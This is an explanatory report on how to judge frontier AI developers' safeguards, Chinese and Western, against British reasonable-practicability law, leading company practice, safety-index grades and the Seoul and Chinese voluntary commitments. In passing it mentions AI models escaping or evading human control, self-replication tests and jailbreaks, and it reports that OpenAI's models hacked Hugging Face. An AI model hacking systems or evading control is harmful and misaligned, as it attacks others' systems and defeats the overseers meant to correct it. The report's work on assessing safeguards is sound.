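# What Should Frontier AI Safeguards Be Measured Against Across Countries: An International Baseline or Western Leading Practice?

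## Why the choice of yardstick matters

Frontier AI developers are the companies and laboratories that build general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Most are in the United States or China. Their models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, and the same abilities could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Researchers also worry about loss of control, where people can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of such harms.

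*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) divides safeguards into containment, deployment and assurance measures. Containment measures are information security that prevents thieves from taking the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) and prevents the model from copying itself elsewhere. Deployment measures prevent misuse, for instance through extra training, filters on questions and answers, or monitoring of users. Assurance measures provide positive evidence that a model is safe, for cases where the other measures are not enough. Many companies describe their measures in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that lists which dangerous capabilities they test for and describes what they will do when a model has them.

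### Why "good enough" needs a comparison

No safeguard eliminates risk, so judging whether a company has done enough always requires a comparison. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes risk management as reducing risk to an acceptable level. Measurement alone cannot determine that level. The paper also points out that frontier AI lacks a stable scientific consensus, and that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models and address narrower systems.

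The companies have not filled the gap themselves. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Their thresholds often use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, and the researchers warn that this could weaken standards collectively, because each company could relax a little whenever the others did and still not fall behind them.

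Safeguards can be measured against leading practice, typical practice or a floor. Leading practice is the strongest set of safeguards that at least one frontier developer has in place. Typical practice is what a company in the middle of the field does. A floor is a minimum that every company must meet, regardless of what others do, and a catastrophic-risk floor would cover only mass casualties and loss of control. In the same study, the median company scored 18% and the best, Anthropic, scored 34%. A company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54%, triple the median, but would still meet little more than half of the criteria. These scores measure written commitments, which may differ from conduct.

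### The test of reasonable practicability

British safety law has an established test for how much protection somebody owes. The classic statement is in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal decision. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary from a British advice charity, the owner could escape civil liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to avoid the breach. Lord Justice Asquith took this to mean comparing the risk with the sacrifice needed to avert it, whether in money, time or trouble. The owner had to show a gross disproportion between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

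A safeguard can therefore be required even if it costs more than the harm it prevents. Suppose a measure costs £3 million and prevents harm worth £1 million. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but the British test may well require it. *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide to keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable" from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to prevent five workers from bruising their knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly proportionate. HSE offers no formula for the cases in between, but it accepts a greater disproportion between cost and benefit when the initial risk is higher.

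HSE's guidelines do not define "gross" and suggest looking at what others did in comparable circumstances, according to Bampton's (2025) slides for the British Occupational Hygiene Society. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* reports that Lord Mance, in a case about the Factories Act 1961, called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". On that view, an employer need only show that it did all that was reasonably practicable, without giving safety extra weight. The criticism does not reject the weighing itself, and HSE still tells its inspectors to look for gross disproportion.

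In most cases inspectors start with relevant good practice instead of doing the calculation. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines good practice as standards for controlling risk that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law. Official codes of practice count, and so may ISO standards, guidance from trade bodies, or an unwritten practice that a whole industry has adopted. HSE arrives at these standards through discussion with employers, trade unions, safety professionals and suppliers, and expects companies to follow them as a minimum. A company may use another method if it can show that the method controls the risk at least as well.

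HSE keeps good practice separate from "best practice", its term for control above the legal minimum. Its guide lists as a fallacy the idea that a high standard becomes compulsory because a few employers have adopted it. Those employers may have had reasons of their own and may later return to the accepted standard. For new technology, there may be no recognised practice to follow. Inspectors then work from first principles. They apply whatever good practice exists, ask what more the company could do, and presume the company will do it unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate.

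For hazards that could harm many people in a single event, HSE adds that good practice alone may not be enough, and it gives sound engineering more weight than arguments about the probability of failure. In the case of frontier AI, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on the case a developer must make that its model is safe, observes that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems to make the severity infinite. It offers the British principle as a remedy. The remedy is only partial, because no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite harm, so the test would demand every conceivable precaution. Something else has to limit what is required, and in Britain that is largely recognised good practice. The choice of what to recognise therefore matters most where the possible harm is worst.

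Simply adopting whatever is technically most advanced as the standard also has critics. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) criticises a draft European rule that would have made developers of high-risk systems reduce risk "as far as possible". It argues that such a rule would let a vaguely defined "state of the art" determine how much risk society bears, and that reasonable practicability would be a better standard.

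### One test for bioweapons assistance, several verdicts

The British test is not binding on laboratories in Beijing or San Francisco, but it is useful here because it separates what some company does from what every company is obliged to do, which are easy to confuse.

Suppose six developers have models of similar ability. Before each release, company A recruits volunteers without biological training and sets them planning tasks that stand in for steps towards making a dangerous pathogen. Half may use the model, and the rest have only a search engine. If the group with the model does much better, A delays the release until its safeguards improve. The trial costs $1 million and takes two weeks. Companies B to F run no comparable trial. All six have signed an international text under which developers "assess severe risks before release".

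If good practice means what the best company does, B to F all fall short from the day A begins its trial. If A then abandoned the trial to save money, all five would comply again without having changed anything. If good practice means what the typical company does, B complies and A does more than it has to. B would fall short only once enough of the others copied A. Under the international text, compliance depends on what "assess" means. B could comply by giving its model a short multiple-choice quiz and filing the result. That standard has the advantage of staying the same when A changes its mind, but the signatories would have to negotiate again to strengthen it.

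HSE's method gives a different result. An inspector would not require B to run the trial merely because A does, but A's trial would count as evidence. Stelling and colleagues make the general point that one company's commitment to a measure undercuts claims that it is impractical, and here A's trial also shows what the measure costs and how long it takes. B would have to explain why $1 million and two weeks are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, when the risk includes a possible mass-casualty attack. That would be hard to do if the trial really lowers the risk, which it does only if the developer acts on the result. If A also repeated the whole trial every week for a tiny gain in accuracy, B could fairly decline to do the same, even though weekly trials would also be leading practice.

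A real case has some of the same features. In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which tested a model from a Beijing company. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models in the test, but less often than the other Chinese models. Z.ai therefore ranks behind the American developers but ahead of the other Chinese ones. It had reported no safeguard results of its own. CAISI scored whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. It also ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters Z.ai uses on its service, while the American models had their developers' filters switched on. This makes the test an uneven comparison of the companies' services, but it is closer to how a stranger would use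 a model that anyone can download.

### The Chinese developers and their reach

Z.ai has plenty of company. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful models openly. The best known are:

- Alibaba, the technology group behind the Qwen models;
- DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up whose R1 model shook global stock markets in January 2025;
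- Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models;
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, which researchers from Tsinghua University founded in 2019.

They are followed by other start-ups, such as MiniMax and StepFun, and by large firms including Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and ByteDance. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. That group may be shrinking. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, describes a field that has narrowed sharply within a year. Even so, a yardstick that fits the practices of three American companies has to make sense for a larger and less settled group.

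Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and alter them. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was hard to track. Graylin and colleagues add that foreign demand now drives revenue growth at the Chinese laboratories.

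A decision about safeguards made in Beijing or Hangzhou thus affects users on other continents, and the developer cannot reverse it. CAISI warns that whoever hosts an open-weight model can remove its refusals. A closed service can tighten its filters and account bans overnight, but these measures offer little protection once the weights are released. Protection then depends largely on what the developer did before release, including whether it tested the model at all.

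Openness also has benefits that should be weighed, because refusals that stop attackers can also stop defenders. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face tried to defend itself with closed American models. Their safeguards blocked the work, so it turned to a Chinese open model instead.

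Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with government rules, and that regulators focus on information security and political content. Biological and chemical misuse gets comparatively little attention. The same report describes a growing network of Chinese institutions that evaluate models, so this is changing. Some of the people Graylin met blamed American limits on computing power, which leave laboratories less of it for testing. In the terms of the Edwards case, this scarcity increases the sacrifice that testing requires but does not reduce the risk.

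### The capability gap in late 2026

Recent estimates mostly put the best Chinese models four to nine months behind the best American ones. The research group Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. CAISI (2026) placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in the spring. GLM-5.2, released in June, had overall abilities similar to those of an American model from the previous December. Barry puts Z.ai's later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) raised the prospect of a gap of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

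Chinese state media prefer another measure. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. Both kinds of figure can be right, because models' scores bunch together near the top of an easy test. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on graduate-level science questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a harder task, rewriting software tools in another programming language, they scored 42% and 78%.

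For safeguards, the lag in months is the more useful measure. A dangerous ability that appears in a closed American model this winter could be available for download by next autumn. If a certain level of skill in biology is enough to help a novice build a weapon, any model with that skill is dangerous, even if it trails the leading models.

### Four questions for any yardstick

The candidate yardsticks are the leading practice of Western companies and several texts with some international standing, such as the commitments companies made in Seoul and the red lines Chinese and Western scientists have jointly proposed. Four questions help compare them.

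Whoever writes a yardstick decides which harms count and whose costs matter. HSE consults the people its standards will affect, while a company that writes its own framework chooses the criteria it will be judged by.

Yardsticks differ in how specific their requirements are. "Assess severe risks" and "run this trial, and hold the model back if it scores above this level" are both rules about testing, but only the second would have caught company B.

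Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to serious steps such as pausing development, so an outsider can hardly tell whether a company has complied. Open weights make some checks easier, since CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and test it. But CAISI couldn't learn from the weights how well Z.ai guards its unreleased models or what the company tested before release.

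Whether a company accepts a yardstick can affect whether it acts on an assessment. An assessor in London can judge Z.ai by a standard that no Chinese company has agreed to, and the judgment may be sound, but Z.ai has little reason to act on it unless its customers or its own government care about it.

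## Western leading practice applied to Chinese developers

No single company has the strongest version of every safeguard, so leading practice combines safeguards from several. In late 2026, most of them come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Applying this standard to DeepSeek or Z.ai means asking which of these safeguards each has, and what reason it could give for lacking the rest.

### What the leading companies do

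Most of these safeguards depend on the frontier safety framework. A framework sets the levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, that trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI's 2025 version has thresholds for biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, with help from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). Holden Karnofsky, who gave the idea its general form, calls these promises "if-then commitments": if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place. People who disagree about whether the capability will ever arrive can still agree on the safeguards, which is useful between countries that see the risk differently.

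A threshold only matters if the company measures how close its model is to reaching it. Zhang and colleagues list three kinds of test that Anthropic and OpenAI used in 2025. Question-and-answer tests check for dangerous knowledge. Agentic tasks have the model carry out many steps on its own. Uplift trials compare people who have the model with people who have only ordinary tools, as company A did in the earlier example. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from an American nonprofit, the leading companies also test versions of their models without refusal training, because refusals could hide what a model can do.

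Anthropic's launch of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how thresholds and safeguards work together. The company could not clearly rule out that the model had reached one of the thresholds in its framework, so it switched on the stronger protections the framework prescribed, without needing proof that the model was dangerous. These protections included tighter security for the model's weights and more resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse).

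Developers report their test results in a system card, a document they publish with the model. Some also give independent testers access before release or pay outsiders who report security flaws. Developers sometimes hold a model back as a safeguard. Anthropic, for example, restricted its Mythos model, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. In June 2026 it released a more heavily protected successor, Fable 5.

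### European and American duties

Lawmakers have made parts of this compulsory. The EU's AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category based on a model's size and capability. Signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is one way for providers to show that they comply. Companies that don't sign must show it by other means.

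Signatories must write a safety and security framework before they place a model on the European market. The Code singles out four risks for special attention:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks;
- loss of control;
- sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people's behaviour.

The framework must define risk tiers by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier beyond what current models can do. The company also estimates when its models might pass the highest tier, so that authorities have time to prepare. It runs lighter tests at set points, for example when training has used a certain amount of computing power. The company has two days to report a model causing serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

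California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and to follow it. Developers must report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the maximum fine is $1 million. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Its text is nearly the same, but it sets a 72-hour deadline and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires independent audits.

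SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds. A company with vague thresholds can easily comply, and one that rewrites its framework is bound only by the new text. The law is therefore better at catching companies that break their commitments than companies whose commitments are weak. The European duties set more substantive requirements. They apply to companies that place models on the EU market, so in principle they bind Chinese developers as much as American ones.

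### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute applies the same criteria to companies from America, Europe and China. Its Summer 2026 index assesses nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a 35-question survey. They then gave the evidence to seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng, the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

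Experts gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The grades follow absolute standards, so one company's improvement does not lower another's grade. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

| Company | Base | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Existential safety |
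|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | UK/US | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | D- | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | D- | C- | F |
| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | F |
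| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

(The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+, but its score falls just short of the 2.3 that a C+ requires.)

A gap in this table separates the top three companies from the rest. Z.ai and Alibaba rank above xAI and Mistral, so being Western does not explain a good grade. The Chinese companies come closest to the leaders on current harms, which covers models' scores on safety benchmarks and companies' responses to incidents, and Z.ai and Alibaba beat Meta in that category. The Chinese companies do worst on risk assessment, where the experts looked for evidence of tests for dangerous capabilities and found almost none. None of the three Chinese companies has published a frontier safety framework.

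According to the index, the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba reflect Chinese regulation more than the companies' own leadership. Chinese law requires providers to register their algorithms, pass a security assessment before launch, label AI-generated content and record where training data came from. Penalties can reach 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of turnover, and regulators can suspend a service. On paper these penalties are much heavier than California's $1 million, so Chinese developers face a stronger authority than American ones for the harms these rules cover. But the rules mostly cover harms other than frontier risks. In mid-2026 no binding Chinese regulation explicitly addressed frontier risks or defined how a company should assess them.

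One reviewer called deferring entirely to government guidance "complete passivity". The criticism is fair where the guidance does not cover bioweapons. But the institute concedes that it is not obvious whether companies more reliably follow their own voluntary promises or the draft standards common in China.

The index also has weaknesses as a measure of safeguards. It relies mostly on what companies disclose, so it often cannot distinguish poor practice from poor disclosure, and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer its survey. It does not grade spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely reveal it. Some indicators are only loosely connected to safety. For example, companies earn credit for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, but a developer could reject that statement and still test its models thoroughly.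 Other indicators, such as reporting to a G7 scheme, could be criticized for Western bias.

### Published results and private tests

The research firm SemiAnalysis took a narrower measure in October 2026. It reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only 31 had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model, and only nine of those results were available by launch. The researchers found some safety disclosure but no matching result for another 13 models, and no disclosure at all for the remaining 813.

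The 3.6% figure is easy to misread. Nine companies made the 857 releases, an average of about 95 each, which suggests that many were small models or minor updates. The period also begins more than two years before Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, when few people anywhere expected a model to come with a test for bioweapons assistance. Zhang and colleagues report that a survey by Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise, counted developers instead and found that three out of 13 had published risk evaluations. That share, 23%, is still low but much higher than 3.6%.

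SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, so its figure alone cannot show how far they trail Western ones. The AI Safety Index allows a rough comparison. All three Chinese companies it graded failed on risk assessment, but so did Mistral, and xAI barely passed.

The number of publications is also a weak measure of how much testing takes place. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results, according to Zhang and colleagues. Other companies may do the same. Companies can have good reasons to keep some details private, since a full account of what a model can do with a pathogen might help an attacker.

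An outsider still cannot give much credit for a test that nobody else has seen. In the *Edwards* case, the mine owner bore the burden of proof, and a developer in the same position would have to produce its evidence. It could show the results to a regulator or an independent evaluator instead of the public. Chinese companies already file assessments with regulators, so a confidential route exists, but these assessments mainly cover content, discrimination, commercial fairness and similar issues. The low count is therefore weak evidence that Chinese companies don't test, but much better evidence that outsiders can't rely on the tests they do run.

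Practice has changed since the count ended. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column from 1 December, lists several recent steps:

- Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model with third-party tests of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company.
- DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether V4 Pro could escape human control.
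- Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro.
- Z.ai carried out security reviews and then released the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages.
- Alibaba added safeguards to its latest flagship and kept the more powerful version closed.

Chang (2026) reports in *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* that Tencent also limited the cybersecurity data it used to train Hy4. When Tencent (2026) announced the model on 4 November, it promised the weights and system cards "in the coming days". Hy4 might therefore count as late under SemiAnalysis's stricter test, which requires a result by launch. For an open-weight model, the date the weights are released matters more, since the company cannot take them back.

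Organisations other than the developers can also publish safety results. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a programme at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated research institute. Companies could register their models for assessment in June and July, and the academy planned to issue certificates and publish the results.

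### The case for using this yardstick

Leading practice is specific enough to check, unlike a promise to "assess severe risks". An assessor can ask Z.ai for its thresholds, its test results and the name of the person who can stop a release, and find out whether each exists.

This standard also describes what companies have already done. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models and publish system cards while competing fiercely and leading the field, so a rival can hardly argue that this much safety work makes competition impossible. A rival could argue that the work is easier for rich companies, and American limits on computing power strengthen that argument for Chinese laboratories. That argument applies to expensive tests, but it does not explain why a company has no written thresholds.

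Adopting existing safeguards also takes less work than inventing new ones, because the leading companies have already worked out which dangers to test for and how to organise the response, and have published much of it. Shanghai AI Laboratory has its own suite of frontier-risk tests, so a Chinese developer need not depend on foreign ones. Tencent and its rivals made changes within a few months, which suggests that companies can move quickly once they want to.

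Open-weight models need a different selection of practices, because a company's filters, user monitoring and account bans do not work on downloaded copies. Pre-release tests and system cards still apply. Staged release and keeping the strongest version closed are among the few ways to act on a bad test result. An assessor should ask Z.ai what test result would have stopped it from releasing the weights, and should not mark it down for lacking account bans on downloaded models, which it cannot impose.

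Zhang and colleagues, who include researchers at Tsinghua, Tongji and Fudan universities, propose that China make frontier safety frameworks mandatory. They start from Chinese emergency law. In February 2025, China's National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers that call for monitoring and prevention. Chinese law divides the handling of emergencies into prevention, early warning, rescue and rebuilding phases. Thresholds with planned safeguards would serve the prevention phase, and regular tests for dangerous capabilities would serve as early warning, as seismic monitoring does for earthquakes.

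The proposal would extend an existing procedure. Under the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, before a company offers a generative model to the public, it documents its training data, data labelling and monitoring plan, and has the model assessed against 31 security risks. Zhang and colleagues would add a frontier safety framework to the documentation and catastrophic-risk tests to the assessment. The framework would name several capability thresholds above the model's current level and state which safeguards the company would add at each. Regulators could let companies choose the thresholds, as California does, or set both the thresholds and the safeguards themselves.

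Chinese regulators are already familiar with the idea, since a February 2024 draft of the standard included instructions for companies to watch for self-replication, malware and help with biological or chemical weapons. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which they find consistent with both the most severe tier of China's disaster relief plan and SB 53. According to Thorbecke, Chinese officials recently announced plans for legislation covering AI's whole life cycle. A law would be a firmer basis than a recommended standard.

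This would back Western practice with an authority that Z.ai has to obey, which it now lacks in China. The proposal has gaps, some of which its authors acknowledge. Companies might underreport what they find, regulators might impose rigid rules, and capability tests can miss dangers that nobody anticipated. Registration also applies to services for the public, so a company could presumably use a dangerous model internally for months before any of these requirements applied. Even so, the proposal makes it difficult to argue that only Western companies could use frontier safety frameworks.

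### What Anthropic's RSP 3.0 changed

A benchmark based on the best company's behaviour falls when that company lowers its standards. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause development of a model if its safety measures were inadequate. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment, citing collective action problems. The Future of Life Institute describes the change as a move from a unilateral pause to "consideration" of one, depending on what competitors do.

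The reasoning is worth considering, because if one careful company stops while its rivals continue, a developer with weaker safeguards may still build a dangerous model. But a commitment that lapses whenever rivals continue offers little protection in a race, when it is most needed. METR's policy director warned of a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually and no clear threshold ever forces a decision.

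Other companies have moved in the same direction. The index's reviewers found that OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had also retreated. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. The institute says such a pause would take effect only if several well-resourced companies in multiple countries, including the United States and China, stopped together on verifiable terms.

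If an assessor judges DeepSeek by what Anthropic does, while Anthropic's willingness to pause depends on what DeepSeek does, the comparison is circular. Each company can justify its conduct by pointing to the other's, so leading practice no longer provides an independent standard, at least for pausing.

Uplift trials may also have lapsed. Zhang and colleagues list them among the tests in Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2025 model cards. A year later, the AI Safety Index found that none of its nine companies had run one for the flagship model it examined. If both accounts are right, the real companies have stopped doing what company A did in the earlier example, and on a strict reading companies like B to F now comply.

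An assessor could avoid this by holding Chinese and Western companies to the strongest safeguards in use by a fixed date, say the end of 2025. Later changes could raise the standard but not lower it. Abandoned measures would still count as evidence of what is possible, though some would carry more weight than others. If a company has run an uplift trial, such trials are possible. A promise to pause is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the company once thought pausing was possible, and its later retreat counts against that view.

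### Whether the best is adequate

Fixing the date would not help if best practice on that date was too weak. The highest overall grade in the Summer 2026 index is a C+, and no company scored above D+ on existential safety, the domain that covers plans for controlling future systems. The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), concluded that even the strongest performers lacked concrete safeguards, independent oversight and credible plans for long-term risk.

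The 2026 edition identifies several gaps. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Almost no company obtains a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations, and one reviewer noted that Anthropic had no independent audit. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model finished only after a period of broad use inside the company. A model able to evade control or help an insider steal secrets could have done so during that period.

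Seven people selected by an advocacy-minded nonprofit made these judgements, and another panel might grade more generously. But Stelling and colleagues' scores support the same conclusion, since even a company that combined all its peers' best commitments would meet only about half of their criteria. A government may also intervene even when the most highly graded company, Anthropic, is satisfied with its own model. Within days of Fable 5's public release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model under an export-control directive that cited national security, though the order does not prove that the model's safeguards were poor.

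For Chinese developers, leading practice therefore works best as evidence of what is practicable. If Anthropic publishes thresholds and DeepSeek does not, DeepSeek should explain why, and "we follow the regulations" is a weak explanation while the regulations omit the risk. Matching Anthropic would raise DeepSeek's score on the index from 0.47 to 2.66, a large improvement, but it would not establish that DeepSeek's models were safe enough to release. Where every company falls short, as with independent audits, comparing companies with the best of them does not reveal the shortfall.

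## The Seoul commitments and China's parallel pledge

An assessor who does not want to measure Z.ai against Anthropic's standards can use the commitments Z.ai itself has signed. In May 2024 Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments alongside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The British and South Korean governments announced these voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including Zhipu and DeepSeek, signed a similar pledge in China.

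### What the Seoul signatories promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists three "outcomes" with eight numbered paragraphs beneath them. Signatories agree to manage the risks of their frontier models, be accountable for doing so, and be appropriately transparent to outsiders, including governments. They also agree to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

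Most of the detail concerns risk management. A company must assess a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It must also set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of situations where a model would pose intolerable risk. It should take advice from trusted parties, which may include the government of the country where it is headquartered. According to a note to the text, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold.

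Under Paragraph IV, companies set out in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and they continue developing or deploying it only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. "In the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards cannot achieve this. The paragraph makes no exception for a company whose competitors continue. It also covers development, so a company could not satisfy it by keeping a dangerous model for internal use.

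The signatories also affirm "current best practices", including red-teaming (having testers attack a model to find its weaknesses), protecting unreleased model weights, encouraging outsiders to report flaws, and helping users recognise AI-generated sound and images. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, the commitments drew inspiration from frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. An assessor who measures against the Seoul commitments therefore still has to look at what the leading companies do, but can concentrate on practices that the signatories accepted.

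### What each company decides for itself

The text does not define "severe" or name any weapon, number of deaths or test. Suppose two signatories have equally capable models, which can help a trained biologist plan a pathogen but cannot guide a beginner. One company sets its threshold at substantial help to a biologist, so it must add safeguards or stop. The other sets its threshold at enabling a beginner to build a weapon, so it can release its model as it is and still keep the commitment.

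The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in the numbered paragraphs, qualifying risk assessment during training, the use of test results and two kinds of contact with governments. A company may also withhold information if it judges that publishing it would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The text names no organisation to check compliance and sets no penalty.

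The scope of the commitments is also uncertain. They apply only to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Z.ai's models trail the best American ones by about half a year, so Z.ai could argue that the commitments don't cover them. The argument is weak, because Chinese models also trailed when the company signed as Zhipu, and there would have been no reason to seek its signature if trailing exempted it. But the definition still ties a company's duties to how its models compare with others, even though the danger depends on what those models can do.

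Even so, the Seoul commitments require more than the international text in the earlier example, which company B could satisfy with a short quiz. Under Seoul, B would also have to publish a threshold, defend it and give examples. B could still choose the quiz, but outsiders could criticise the threshold and B's defence of it.

### The signatories

Sixteen organisations signed at first. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the official page, records an update on 7 February 2025 that added more. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified the newcomers as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. This brought the total to 20:

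- **United States:** Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI;
- **China:** Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI;
- **South Korea:** Naver and Samsung Electronics;
- **United Arab Emirates:** G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute;
- **Canada:** Cohere;
- **France:** Mistral AI.

Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Tencent did not. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer (2025) reports that the organisers tried to recruit more Chinese companies before the summit and that the low turnout did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest. China's government did not sign the Seoul Declaration, a separate statement by governments at the same summit, although it signed the declarations at the previous summit in Britain and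 at the one in Paris the following year.

### The Chinese pledge and its later rounds

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance launched its AI Safety Commitments on 24 December 2024. The alliance works closely with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology that also tests models. This link to the ministry gives the pledge more official weight than its voluntary form suggests.

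AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an English version of the pledge, lists the first 17 signatories. They include Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent, ByteDance's cloud business and the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom. Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are also on the list, so every Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments has also signed the domestic pledge, while Moonshot has signed neither.

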